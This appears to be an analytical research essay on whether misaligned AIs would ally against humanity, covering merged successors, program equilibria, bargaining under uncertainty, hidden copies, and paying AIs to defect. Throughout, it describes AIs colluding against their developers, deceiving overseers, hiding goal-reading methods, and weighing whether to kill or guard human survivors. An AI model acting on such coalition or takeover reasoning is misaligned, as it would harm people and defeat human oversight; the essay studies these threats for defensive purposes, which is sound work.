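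The idea of merging is at least ten years older. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared two AIs with two companies that want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and guess what the other side knows. Companies that merge avoid this, but must keep managers and staff working for the new owners year after year. Dai suggested that AIs could avoid both problems by building a third AI to pursue a weighted average of their goals, checking it during construction, and transferring everything they own to it. He thought this would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

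The meaning of "value handshake" varies. AISafety.info's *What is a "value handshake"?* predicts that AIs with incompatible goals would split the universe into chunks, and mentions merging only for AIs with compatible goals. It adds that a handshake might be acceptable for people if one of the AIs shared human values. If none did, handshakes would undermine any plan that relies on the AIs to keep each other in check.

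### Dividing the prize

Suppose AI A has a 60% chance of winning a war against AI B over a prize worth 1, and the war would destroy 30% of the prize. Fighting is worth 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 to A and 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 to B. Any split that gives A between 0.42 and 0.72 therefore leaves both at least as well off as a war would.

A 60–40 split is in that range, but so are an even split and a 57–43 split, which shares the savings from peace equally. Relative strength limits the possible deals but doesn't determine which one the AIs reach, so they would still have to bargain, and either might hold out for more.

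A split also lasts only while each side's chance of winning a war stays roughly the same. A, with 60% of the prize, would gain by attacking once its chance of winning passed 86%, and B, with 40%, once its chance passed 57%. AIs can copy themselves onto whatever hardware they acquire, so the odds between two of them might change fast. This is the commitment problem again, and a merger would remove it because only one agent would be left.

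### Why merging can beat a split

Merging can also produce more of what each side wants. Suppose the prize is 100 tonnes of steel wire and 100 tonnes of sheet brass. A tonne of wire makes 10 crates of paperclips or 2 of thumbtacks, and a tonne of brass makes 2 crates of paperclips or 10 of thumbtacks.

| | Crates of paperclips | Crates of thumbtacks |
|---|---|---|
| A and B split each metal 60–40 | 720 | 480 |
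| A merged successor uses everything | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The successor scores each crate of paperclips at 0.6 and each crate of thumbtacks at 0.4. A tonne of wire is then worth 6 as paperclips and only 0.8 as thumbtacks, while a tonne of brass is worth 1.2 as paperclips and 4 as thumbtacks. The successor therefore makes paperclips from the wire and thumbtacks from the brass, which serves both goals better. A and B could get the same result by swapping metals after a split, but they would have to trust each other to deliver.

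A weighted sum can also leave the weaker party with nothing. If there is only one metal and a tonne of it makes 10 crates of either product, that tonne is worth 6 as paperclips and 4 as thumbtacks. The successor therefore makes only paperclips, and B gets no thumbtacks despite having agreed to a 60–40 mix.

Weights of 60 and 40 produce a 60–40 mix only if the value of each extra crate falls at the right rate. If the value of each goal grows with the logarithm of its share, the successor chooses x, the share for paperclips, to maximise 0.6 log x + 0.4 log(1 − x). The maximum is where 0.6/x = 0.4/(1 − x), which gives x = 0.6. AIs whose goals don't work this way would need to write the shares into the successor's instructions. Otherwise, B should refuse to sign.

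### Adding up goals, and disagreeing about the facts

The economist John Harsanyi gave the standard argument for weighted sums in 1955. He assumed that each member of a group ranks risky prospects by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's score multiplied by its probability, and that the group as a whole does the same. He also assumed that the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its members are. Under these assumptions, the group's score must be a weighted sum of the members' scores. The theorem does not determine the weights, so the members' relative strength could decide them.

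Harsanyi's result requires everyone to agree on the probabilities. Andrew Critch and colleagues later studied agents who disagree about them, and found that the best deal, as each side sees it, gives more weight over time to whichever side predicted events better.

For example, suppose A and B start with equal weights. A thinks there is an 80% chance that a distant planet is rich in metal, and B thinks there is a 20% chance. If the planet turns out to be rich, A's weight rises to 0.8 and B's falls to 0.2. If it turns out to be poor, the weights move the other way. If each side's share of the prize matches its weight, each expects a share of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 by its own estimate, more than the 0.5 it started with. Both would therefore agree to the bet, though at least one of them is too confident. After a few such bets, a parent with poor forecasts might have almost no influence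 over the successor it helped to build.

### Merging after victory or before it

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* treats a merged successor as an obvious way for AIs to share their gains. It assumes that superintelligent systems would learn to specify their own goals exactly, even if those goals began as unreadable arrays of numbers. They could then confirm that a successor had the agreed mix of goals. People could not join the deal because they still could not tell whether a proposed successor shared their values. An AI could teach them how, but that would only add another party with a claim to the gains.

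The essay accepts that the AIs could not build this successor while people were still around, so they could merge only after humanity's defeat. It treats the mechanism as plausible but unnecessary, because its main argument rests on how easily powerful systems could bargain with each other.

In *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario that Alexander helped to write, the merger comes before the common threat is gone. In one of its two endings, an American system called Agent-5 and a Chinese one called DeepCent-2 have different misaligned goals but secretly agree to support each other against people. They encourage an arms race between their governments, then propose a peace in which both are replaced by a successor they design together, Consensus-1. It pursues a compromise between the two AIs' goals, though the governments believe it will serve their countries, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone.

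The scenario helps readers see what steps a merger would involve, but it isn't evidence that those steps are likely, because its writers chose the plot. It also doesn't independently support Alexander's earlier idea, because he contributed to the scenario.

In *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen finds the deal implausible because one AI is much stronger than the other and negotiation would be difficult. The imbalance does not necessarily rule out a deal. If A would win 90% of the time, fighting is worth 0.63 to A and 0.07 to B, so peace still saves 0.30. Gatlen's stronger objection is that an advanced AI may hold back work on its direct successor for fear that the successor will not share its values. It would presumably worry even more about a successor that a rival had helped design.

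The AIs might instead build a joint enforcer and go on existing themselves. A reader's comment on *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control?* imagines an enforcer called Consensus-1 that limits one AI to 25% of the resources of space and another to 50%, and leaves the rest to human markets. The two AIs would only have to agree on property rules, not merge their goals, but both could still look for ways around those rules.

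### Programs that read each other

The mathematical theory of promises that the other side can check usually starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other loses 1. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 0.

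Now suppose each player submits a program that reads the other program's code before choosing. One such program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 2. If only one does, it defects and the other player gets at most 0.

McAfee and Howard found this result in the 1980s, according to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of programs, one for each player, where neither player can gain by replacing their own.

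Matching code is a fragile basis for trust. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if one player adds a comment to its program, the other program defects, even though the comment doesn't affect how the code runs. AIs from rival companies would differ much more than that.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) offers a sturdier design, in which programs look for a mathematical proof that the other side will cooperate. The simplest of them cooperates only if it finds one, so a defector can never exploit it. Two such programs cooperate with each other instead of waiting forever, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. It says that when a system can prove "if this claim has a proof, it is true", it can prove the claim itself. Here the claim is that both programs cooperate. If it had a proof, both programs would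 find the proof and cooperate, making the claim true. By Löb's theorem, the proof therefore exists, so both programs cooperate.

A program can also simulate its opponent and respond to the simulated behavior. To keep two such programs from simulating each other endlessly, each sometimes acts without running a simulation. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that this approach is easy to implement and works even against programs that are hard to interpret, although it cannot support every agreement that is possible in theory. An AI would also need a working copy of its rival to simulate it, and the rival might be unwilling to provide one.

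### Can one AI read another's goals?

*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* expresses doubt that AIs will have explicit goals to merge, and compares AIs reading each other's code to people reading each other's brain scans. The comparison fits today's language models, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that their developers only partly understand.

The important question is therefore how much cooperation partial knowledge can support. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) studied programs that receive only some information about each other. They proved that if both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the other side observes, reading code adds nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players then defect, as they would without access to each other's code.

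They also ran simulations with eight short programs, in which the more successful programs became more common. With full transparency, every simulated population ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Cooperation generally rose as transparency increased from low levels, except in a few narrow ranges. This supports the idea that AIs cooperate more when they can see more of each other. But these were simple programs playing a known game, and checking one of them is very different from checking an AI model.

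An AI that cannot read its rival could try testing it. Duclaux and colleagues warn that tests deter cheating only if the AI being tested cannot tell them apart from the real event. If it recognises a test, it can pass and then act differently when the stakes are real.

AIs with different owners would have less information about each other's goals. Companies can examine their own models' internal numbers but keep them secret from competitors. If a rival AI had a way to read a model's goals, the model's developer would probably have it too, and could use it to discover that the AIs were conspiring. To avoid this, the AIs would have to invent the method themselves and keep it secret. In *AI 2027*, the American system does this by making its research too confusing for people to follow.

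### Hidden copies and reserves

Even a perfect reading of a program shows only what that copy will do. Its owner could have another copy elsewhere, with different instructions and separate hardware.

*AI 2027* suggests that the two sides replace their systems gradually, each checking that the other keeps pace. If one side breaks the deal, the part of its infrastructure that already runs the successor turns against it. The table gives invented numbers for two AIs that start with 100 units of force each. In this example, all of the successor's units fight the side that broke the deal, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total force.

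| Share of both sides replaced | Cheat's chance of winning | Cheat's chance with 40 hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 58% |
| 30% | 35% | 46% |
| 80% | 10% | 25% |
| 100% | 0% | 17% |

Cheating becomes less attractive at every step. Once the replacement is complete, a side that cheated by hiding units could expect only 0.17 × 0.7 = 0.12 of the prize from a war, whereas the successor already devotes half the prize to that side's goals. The successor would also be hunting for the hidden units.

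Gradual replacement therefore makes hidden reserves less dangerous than they first appear, but it makes the successor's design critical. If one side has planted a flaw that biases the successor in its favour, each step of the replacement gives that side more of the other's forces.

### Agreeing on who would win

Alexander assumed that two superintelligent AIs would both know each side's odds of winning a war. If they don't, there may be no split of the prize that both prefer to fighting. Suppose A thinks it would win 80% of the time and B thinks it would win 70% of the time. If war would destroy 30% of the prize, A expects to get 56% of the original prize by fighting and B expects 49%. Those shares add up to 105%, so no split can give both sides as much as they expect from war.

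Skill at prediction may not solve this, because the answer can depend on what the other side is hiding. An AI that has found a weakness in its rival's software could reveal the weakness to prove its strength, but the rival would then repair it. Japan faced the same difficulty before its war with Russia in 1904.

The less a war would destroy, the less the two sides can disagree about who would win and still reach a deal. If war would destroy 30% of the prize, a deal is possible as long as the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 143%. If AIs could fight mainly by hacking and destroyed only 5%, the limit would fall to 105%.

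### A promise to merge later

AIs that planned to defeat humanity first and merge afterwards would also have to trust the deal long before they could carry it out. Suppose A and B agree before the attack on weights of 60 for A and 40 for B. The campaign then leaves B in control of most of the surviving data centres, with a 70% chance of beating A. Fighting A is now worth 0.49 to B, so B will no longer accept the agreed 0.40.

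The two can still avoid a war by merging on new terms, but A will get at most 0.51 instead of the 0.60 it was promised. Bulgaria was in a similar position in 1913, when Serbian troops held towns that the two countries' treaty had given to Bulgaria. Each AI would therefore have to judge the offer by how strong it expected to be after the joint attack. It would also have a reason to hold back during the attack and let its partner take the losses, which affects whether AIs would join at all.

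Merging before the attack would avoid this, but the AIs would have to build and test a successor under human supervision, then transfer control to it. They would have to do so unnoticed or, as in *AI 2027*, persuade people to help. They might instead rewrite themselves in advance so that their code bound them to keep the bargain, as in a program equilibrium. Each would then need to read the other's new code and be sure it would still be running when it was time to share the prize. Developers who retrained either system, or restored an earlier version of it, could erase the promise without knowing it existed.

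## Would misaligned AIs refuse to ally because they expect to fall out later?

An AI that joins an attack on humanity has to guess whether the allies will later share the gains or fight over them, and how strong it will be by then. According to the argument from foresight, the prospect of a fight would keep misaligned AIs from allying at all. The last of the argument's five premises is the hardest to defend.

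### The first four premises

The argument assumes several misaligned AIs with different goals. A commenter on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a repost of Vitalik Buterin's critique of the AI 2027 scenario, pointed out that rival companies would train their AIs with similar methods and data, so the AIs might be alike. If two AIs seek the same outcome, a victory by either could achieve it. But two AIs that each seek resources for themselves would compete even if their training had been identical.

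For misaligned AIs to ally against humanity, humanity must also stand in the way of them all. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein explains that almost any goal is easier to pursue with more power, so AIs with very different goals could all resist an off-switch or a ban on improving themselves. Some AIs may have less reason to fight humanity. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, which concerns AIs that hide their real goals, gives the examples of an AI that cares about its own well-being and one that cares about animal welfare. People could satisfy either without giving up much.

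The next premise, that the victors would fight each other, is less certain. They might divide what they won or build a merged successor. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter under Kokotajlo's post, expects AIs to plan a takeover so that each keeps some bargaining power afterwards and none has to rely on the others' promises. Foresight, the fourth premise, makes such planning easier. It also does not guarantee that AIs would refuse to ally, since the Balkan allies foresaw a dispute over Macedonia and still went to war together.

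### Comparing the options

Even if all four premises hold and a later war is certain, an AI still needs a reason to prefer staying out of the alliance. In this invented example, two equally strong AIs together have a 60% chance of defeating humanity, for a prize worth 1. Failure is worth nothing to them, and a later war between them would destroy 40% of the prize. In the last row, one AI is weaker and has only a 20% chance of winning the later war.

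| What the AI expects after victory | Calculation | Value of joining |
|---|---|---|
| A peaceful, equal split | 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.30 |
| War as likely as not | Average of 0.30 and 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Certain war between equals | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.18 |
| Certain war that it would probably lose | 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.6 | 0.07 |

The certainty of war lowers the value of joining to 0.18 for each of the two equal AIs, so each still joins unless staying out is worth more. If staying out were worth 0.05, either would refuse only if the war destroyed more than five-sixths of the prize.

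In the contest behind the alliance puzzle, a player who stays independent can expect 1/9 of the prize. A misaligned AI that stays out of an alliance may have much worse prospects, because its developer may retrain it or replace it with a newer version. If the other AI attacks anyway and wins, the one that stayed out will face the victor alone.

The weaker AI has less to lose by refusing, so anyone hoping to break up the pair should start with it. Joining is worth only 0.07 to the weaker AI, compared with 0.29 to its stronger partner. The partner could promise a peaceful split, but the weaker AI would have little reason to believe the promise unless other members made the coalition self-enforcing.

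### The colonial analogy

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that people would struggle to make staying out of an alliance attractive enough to AIs, because powerful rivals bargain more easily with each other than with the weak. It imagines two hostile industrial nations that both want to colonise a tribe's land. A clever member of the tribe offers to help one nation trap the other. But the two nations talk to each other far more often than to the tribe, and both soon see what is going on. The nation that was to be trapped offers the other a better deal, and they agree to cheat the tribe instead.

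A reader replied that real colonisers raced and fought each other for land and seldom cooperated, while local peoples took different sides. The essay's author asked how often colonised peoples had ended up better off for this rivalry. The reader answered that their fates varied greatly, but did not claim that they had generally benefited. In what became the United States, the Cherokee fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot, and the reader thought their choices of allies had probably mattered.

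Rivalry among Europeans did not save most of these peoples from conquest, and AIs that never ally could likewise be disastrous for people. But colonial history is a poor guide to whether AIs would ally, because a colonial power could often conquer a territory by itself. The argument that AIs will refuse to ally because they expect to fall out later matters most when no AI can win alone.

The history is more useful as a warning about choosing a protector. If Anyone Builds It's *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online companion to a book on AI risk, describes how the East India Company helped Mir Jafar, the commander of Bengal's forces, become Bengal's ruler, and before long effectively ruled Bengal itself. Europeans also broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist, though they mostly kept some of the treaties.

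Developers may be able to limit how much AIs can bargain. Another reader of the essay noted that much software erases all trace of a request after handling it. An AI that worked this way would not remember earlier talks with a rival. But developers cannot assume such isolation, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 coordinated.

### Would AIs side with each other or with people?

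In the comments under Kokotajlo's post, Finnveden wrote that if there were several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned ones, they would probably be willing and able to overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. Another commenter suggested that one AI might instead help people defeat two others, in return for perhaps 80% of future resources rather than a third. Thane Ruthenis replied that people could neither enforce such a deal nor check that it was genuine. In Ruthenis's view, the AI would betray people once they were no longer useful, and it would design any tool it gave them for testing its honesty to fool them.

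Tom Davidson asked why AIs would collude with each other rather than with some group of people. A single AI that sided with people could expose all the others. He also thought people could make more credible promises, because they can use legal institutions that they intend to uphold. AIs seizing power would be breaking the law and lying to people, so each would have reason to doubt the others' word. Davidson compared them to revolutionaries who turn on one another after undermining the rule of law.

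This comparison is persuasive only if the AIs cannot read each other's goals. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a used-car dealer who is honest with mechanics and cheats everyone else. An AI might similarly lie to people, who cannot read its intentions, and keep its word to AIs that can. But until AIs learn to read each other's goals, they have good reason to distrust a partner they have seen deceive its own developer.

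Finnveden supported offering AIs deals but doubted that this would reliably prevent a takeover. He thought people would more likely than not fail to make a credible offer of a large share of future resources, even if such an offer would be enough. He also expected that once AIs became capable enough, people would be unable to tell which ones were misaligned. Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs would be competent enough to make useful deals and that people might not be. But he thought people could understand some kinds of evidence, such as an AI's attempt to copy itself out of its developer's control.

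The risk that a member will inform on the others weakens a coalition before any later war does. Suppose each AI in the example thinks there is a 20% chance that its partner will warn people and ruin the attack. Their chance of success falls from 60% to 48%, and if war is certain to follow, the value of joining falls from 0.18 to 0.14. The risk is greater in a larger group. If ten AIs each have an independent 10% chance of informing, there is only a 35% chance that all ten stay silent. But AIs with similar training may all make the same choice, in which case a larger group would give people little extra protection.

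### The price of a credible offer

Ruthenis's objection applies to deals in which people give an AI power and trust it to leave them something. People take less risk if they pay the AI only after it delivers. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* proposes immediately paying AIs that admit to being misaligned, perhaps with tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing time in a secure environment or spending on a cause. AIs that cooperated when betrayal would have helped a takeover would receive far more, once people had the tools to verify what each AI had done.

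AIs cannot sign contracts, so Redwood Research suggests that developers donate to a foundation whose trustees would represent an AI's interests. In return, the AI might stop sabotaging safety research, or reveal the signals it uses to collude with other AIs.

An AI would have reasons to doubt such an offer. Researchers sometimes teach AIs invented facts, so an AI might suspect that the deal is invented too. In 2024 some users promised ChatGPT $2,000 for a better answer without intending to pay. An AI that negotiates also takes a bigger risk than the people it talks to, because it may forget the conversation while they remember what it revealed.

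The next table continues the example of the two AIs. It shows the smallest share of future resources that would persuade an AI to help people, depending on how likely it thinks people are to hand over that share. The table assumes that people would win 95% of the time if one AI helped them, and that an AI's gain is proportional to its share of resources.

| What the AI expects if it joins the attack | 50% chance of payment | 90% chance of payment |
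|---|---|---|
| A peaceful, equal split | 63% | 35% |
| War as likely as not | 51% | 28% |
| Certain war between equals | 38% | 21% |
| Certain war that it would probably lose | 15% | 8% |

People should refuse to offer the AI more than a share of about 58%, because they have a 40% chance of keeping everything without a deal. If the AI expects a peaceful split with its partner and only half trusts people, no deal is possible. If it instead expects a war with its partner, people can win it over by offering 38%. Expecting to fall out can therefore keep an AI from joining the alliance, but only if people make it an offer.

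The other AI could respond by offering more. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs* expects some bidding but sees two limits on it. If an AI can raise people's chance of winning by only one percentage point, they will never offer it more than 1% of the future. And if it asks for too much, people and the other AI could make a deal instead. The other AI's offer is also worth little if everyone expects that AI to start a war after victory.

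Goldstein gives reasons why people and AIs might fail to agree even when a deal would benefit both. AI abilities are hard to measure, and people and AIs have never fought a war from which either side could judge its chances. People who think of AIs as docile tools may feel sure they would win and offer nothing. If the two sides disagree enough about who would win, no split will satisfy both. The same can happen between two AIs.

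AIs may also become stronger quickly, so people have reason to fear that an AI will later demand better terms. An off-switch agreement is particularly difficult because accepting the switch makes the AI weaker from then on. Goldstein suggests giving AIs property and contract rights, which would let them gain from trade and make peace worth more to them. His analysis covers AIs with roughly human-level power, since he thinks a much stronger AI would lose too little in a war to need a bargain.

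### Modest wants and impatience

The argument from foresight is most convincing for an AI that wants something a tiny fraction of future resources could provide. Suppose it scores an outcome as 1 if it gets enough and 0 otherwise. Joining the attack is worth 0.60 if the victors will share peacefully, but only 0.30 if they will fight, because it then has an even chance of losing everything. If it half believes an offer from people, that offer is worth 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. This AI would join the attack if it expected peace with its partner but would side with people if it expected war, and people could keep almost all future resources.

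Redwood Research expects people to hold back most of the payment until society is stable and they can check what the AI did. If an AI values each year at 90% of the one before, a payment ten years away is worth only 35% of its face value, while spoils two years away are worth 81% of theirs. An impatient AI may also care little about a war that would come long after the victory. Both effects weaken the argument from foresight. Early payments would help, which is one reason *Let's compensate misaligned AIs* includes them.

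### Weak AIs now and strong ones later

Redwood Research thinks deals are most useful with early AIs that have less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI might help a more capable successor take over, but it would gain only if the successor won and either shared its goals or chose to reward it. The successor does not exist yet, so it cannot promise anything, whereas people can make an offer today.

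*Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* gives a formula for this choice. In an invented example, an AI values payment from people at 10. It values a takeover by other AIs at 20 even if they pay it nothing, because their goals partly overlap with its own, and payment from them would add 5.

| | People's chance if it helps them | People's chance if it betrays them | Value of helping | Value of betrayal |
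|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AI | 72% | 70% | 12.8 | 7.5 |
| Strong AI | 90% | 40% | 11 | 15 |

The weak AI sides with people because it can hardly change who wins and would like to be rewarded if people win. The strong AI betrays them. But if the AIs' goals did not overlap at all, a takeover without a reward would be worth nothing to the strong AI, and it would side with people too (9 against 3).

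So differences between AIs could protect people even if the AIs never expected to fight each other. The proposal recommends varying the architecture or the order of the training data between generations, so that a misaligned successor would not share its predecessor's goals. It acknowledges that this may not work, because the task an AI learns to do may shape its goals regardless of how developers train it.

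The proposal offers much less hope about AIs above human level, because two of them might communicate secretly, understand how the other makes decisions, and rewrite their own code to make binding promises. It does not specify how far above human level AIs would have to be before this became a serious danger.

An agreement with a weak AI may also not bind the stronger AI it becomes. If Anyone Builds It cautiously compares this to adults who feel no obligation to keep promises they made at age four. People dealing with a weak AI would therefore do better to ask for help it can give immediately, such as exposing a vulnerability or another AI's plans, than for a promise of good behaviour later.

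## Would a defeated humanity still hold an AI coalition together?

If several misaligned AIs allied and won, peace between them might depend on how much strength people had left. Phillips and Wolford found that a defeated side that is still powerful can keep victorious states from fighting each other. Applying this finding to AIs is an inference from how states behave, since no coalition of AIs has ever won a war.

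### Degrees of defeat

Humanity could die out, survive without power, or lose most of the world while keeping some industry, weapons or computers.

| Outcome | What people could still do that every AI would fear |
|---|---|
| Extinction | Nothing |
| Survival without power | Little at first, though they might slowly rebuild, or build a new AI if they got hold of enough computers |
| Partial defeat | Damage power grids and networks that all the AIs use, retake lost ground, or build a new AI with different goals |

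Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives a rough guess that, if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about half of all living people would die and the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. Most of the extinction risk comes from AIs building so much industry that the Earth becomes uninhabitable, rather than from deliberate killing. On these numbers, humanity would most likely survive a complete takeover, but without power. The estimate does not cover how likely a partial defeat is.

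*Understanding the impact of extreme war outcomes on future fights* (2026) argues that severe defeat suppresses and redirects a state's tendency to fight. If a defeated humanity responded in the same way, some people might give up and others might fight for one AI against another.

### What people could still threaten

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three things the United States might do alone against an AI that had spread around the world: explode nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics with electromagnetic pulses, try to shut down the internet, or release specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue one.

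None of these options looks reliable. One nuclear explosion would produce a strong electromagnetic pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Buildings also weaken the pulse, and one with metal siding and no windows would cut it to a tenth of its strength. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack on them. The internet has too many alternative routes to shut down easily, and the programs sent to hunt the AI might themselves escape control. Vermeer also warns that people could destroy the power and communications they needed to keep fighting.

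These options require a government that still controls missiles or networks, so they would be available only after a partial defeat. But even an unreliable weapon might discourage the AIs from fighting each other. If they all ran on the same power grid, a pulse would damage them all, whatever their goals. An AI with shielded computers and its own power supply would have less to fear, and might welcome an attack that weakened its partner.

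A new AI could be a greater danger to the victors than the defeated humans themselves. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares argues that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing them would be easier than monitoring them closely enough to prevent it. A commenter replied that guarding each person with several superintelligences would take few resources compared with feeding that person.

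The commenter's estimate assumes the guards all work for the same side. If rival AIs shared the work, one might arm the people it was guarding and use them against its partner. Cheap surveillance would keep people from escaping on their own, but a guard could still let them out.

### When survivors bind the victors and when they divide them

Survivors on the defeated side can hold a coalition together if a war among the victors would give them a chance to recover. They can also divide it, because one victor may recruit them against another, as Britain and Austria did with France in 1815. A defeated enemy may also act on its own against only one of the victors, as the Ottomans did when they retook Edirne from Bulgaria in 1913.

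Timothy Crawford's *The Power to Divide* describes how a state can use rewards and concessions to draw another state away from a more dangerous enemy. Rivals can make offers too, which leads to a bidding war. After a takeover, AIs might bid for people's help, and people with something left to offer might try to start the bidding.

In this invented example, two AIs each hold half of a prize worth 1, and a war between them would destroy a fifth of the prize. Each attacks only if it expects to end up with more than the 0.50 it already has. People's help raises the attacker's chance of winning from 50% to 75% if the AIs are equally strong, and from 70% to 85% if the attacker is stronger. In return, people receive a tenth of what the attacker wins.

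| Survivors | Expected gain from attacking an equal | Expected gain for an AI with a 70% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| None, or too weak to matter | 0.40: peace | 0.56: war |
| Useful and easy for one AI to control | 0.54: war | 0.61: war |
| Useful, but with a 20% chance of retaking everything if the AIs fight | 0.43: peace | 0.49: peace |

Surviving humans divide the AIs if human help could decide a conflict between them and one AI could control the humans alone. They keep the AIs together if a war between the AIs would give humans a real chance of taking everything back. If humans are too weak to decide such a war or use it to regain power, peace depends on the AIs themselves.

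A new division of the prize could prevent some of these wars. The AI with a 70% chance might accept 0.60 instead of fighting, if its partner could trust it not to demand more later. But if the AIs are equal and either could recruit the survivors, each expects 0.54 from recruiting them first. No division can give both that much, so they would need to stop each other from recruiting, perhaps by guarding people jointly.

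### Why a weaker AI might want people to survive

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model of self-enforcing coalitions, where the stronger side always wins, a weaker AI has another reason to leave people some power. Suppose two AIs have strengths of 5 and 4, and people still have 2.

If one AI has 5 units of power, another has 4, and humanity has 2, the stronger AI can't remove the weaker one, because the weaker AI and humanity have 6 between them. If humanity disappeared, the stronger AI would remove the weaker one. The weaker AI therefore refuses to help destroy humanity, even though the two AIs could easily do it together. People also refuse to join either AI against the other, because the AI they helped could then remove them.

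An AI that foresaw the coalition breaking up after humanity's defeat might join an attack on humanity but try to stop it before victory was complete. The AIs' fear of each other could therefore make humanity's partial defeat more likely than its extinction. Tsar Alexander I wanted France left strong for a similar reason.

This protection is fragile because the stronger AI could remove both of the others if people's strength fell below 1 or its own grew from 5 to 7. The model also treats people as a single player, but survivors in different countries might accept different offers.

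### Eliminating, guarding or courting the survivors

Killing the surviving humans would remove the danger that they might build another AI or join a rival. But if the AIs had stayed together mainly because they feared a human recovery, it would also remove their reason for unity. In the first payoff table, killing survivors who might have retaken everything raises the stronger AI's expected gain from attacking its partner from 0.49 to 0.56, which is enough for it to start a war.

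Killing everyone would probably take a deliberate effort. RAND concluded in a 2025 report, quoted by The Sociable, that nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering would not plausibly cause extinction unless someone intended it, and that even then the attacker would have to overcome "significant constraints". Each AI in a coalition would prefer its partner to spend its resources on that effort, because an AI that held back would be stronger afterwards. The campaign itself could therefore cause a dispute.

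Guarding the human survivors leaves more choices open than killing them, since an AI can still kill or recruit them later but can't bring them back. Neither AI should want to leave the other in sole charge of the survivors, because the other could then kill or recruit them. Dividing them into separate zones would avoid some arguments over joint control, but it would also give each AI people it could recruit. Wolford traces the later wars in divided Korea and Vietnam to rivalries that arose as the winning coalition of 1945 broke up.

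AIs would have the most reason to seek human allies soon after a takeover, when they might still need people to run power stations, repair machines or operate weapons. Redwood Research suggests that AIs might kill fewer people to keep human allies for a transitional period. Once robots could do the same work, people would have much less to bargain with.

A third AI might protect people even if it had no use for them. Niou, Ordeshook and Rose quote George Quester's account of the balance of power, in which states outside a war help the side that seems to be losing so that the winner cannot absorb it and become a "colossus". An AI might likewise defend people's remaining factories to keep a rival from taking them. But it would be defending the factories rather than the people, and might be just as satisfied to take the factories itself.

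### Would the victors leave people a share?

A united group of AIs might give up very little by sparing people. Redwood Research estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Even a slight wish to keep people alive could be enough for the AIs to do so. Redwood Research puts the chance that AIs would have at least that much motive at about 85%, either because they cared a little themselves or because someone else would reward them for it.

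Soares is much less hopeful. He thinks making an AI care about people even slightly is almost as hard as aligning it fully. An AI that did care might still replace people with an altered version it liked better.

Paul Christiano, replying to Soares in *But why would the AI kill us?*, thought that even tiny preferences could decide whether AIs spare people, because sparing them takes so few resources. But he considered conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die out after a takeover. An AI racing against others can lose a large part of what it would have won if it is delayed by a few days, a delay that would hardly matter if the AIs had settled their differences.

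Suppose two equal AIs each double their industry every month, and one pauses for a month to avoid poisoning the air. The other then has twice as much industry, and the share of the one that paused falls from half to a third. Even an AI that would rather spare people might decide that pausing would leave it too far behind.

Christiano's argument depends on the contest lasting long enough for such delays to matter. Soares expected a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, which would end the race early. If he is right, the winner could spare people without losing much, but it would no longer need them as allies and might not want to spare them.

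A split between the AIs could give people more influence but also put them in more danger. A settlement that left people a share would be safest if the AIs agreed to slow down together, so that none of them lost ground by keeping the settlement. After a partial defeat, people might help enforce the agreement, but survivors without power would depend on the AIs to keep it.

### Where the comparison with states fails

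Defeated states usually recover slowly. Germany took about twenty years after its defeat in 1918 to fight another great-power war. If AIs doubled their industry every month, it would be more than 4,000 times larger after a year, so ordinary human recovery would soon stop worrying them. Unless people kept weapons that remained dangerous, any lasting threat would probably have to come from a new AI, which might grow as fast as the victors.

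Fast growth would also make the balance between the AIs unstable. The great powers at Vienna could divide land roughly according to strength and expect the result to hold for years, but two AIs might have to renegotiate every few weeks. A human remnant strong enough to deter a war might be too weak to matter a month later.

If one AI in the coalition defeated another, the loser might return from copies it had left on hidden computers, whereas a state cannot restore a destroyed army from a backup. People who controlled a few data centres could shelter a copy in exchange for protection. The victor would then have a reason to search or destroy those data centres, even if people had no plans to resist.

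Fighting also exhausts states in ways that might not affect AIs. In 1913 Bulgaria's army had to attack or go home for the harvest. AIs would need electricity and spare parts, but no harvest would force them to choose between attacking and disbanding. They could keep watching the survivors, and each other, for as long as their machines worked.
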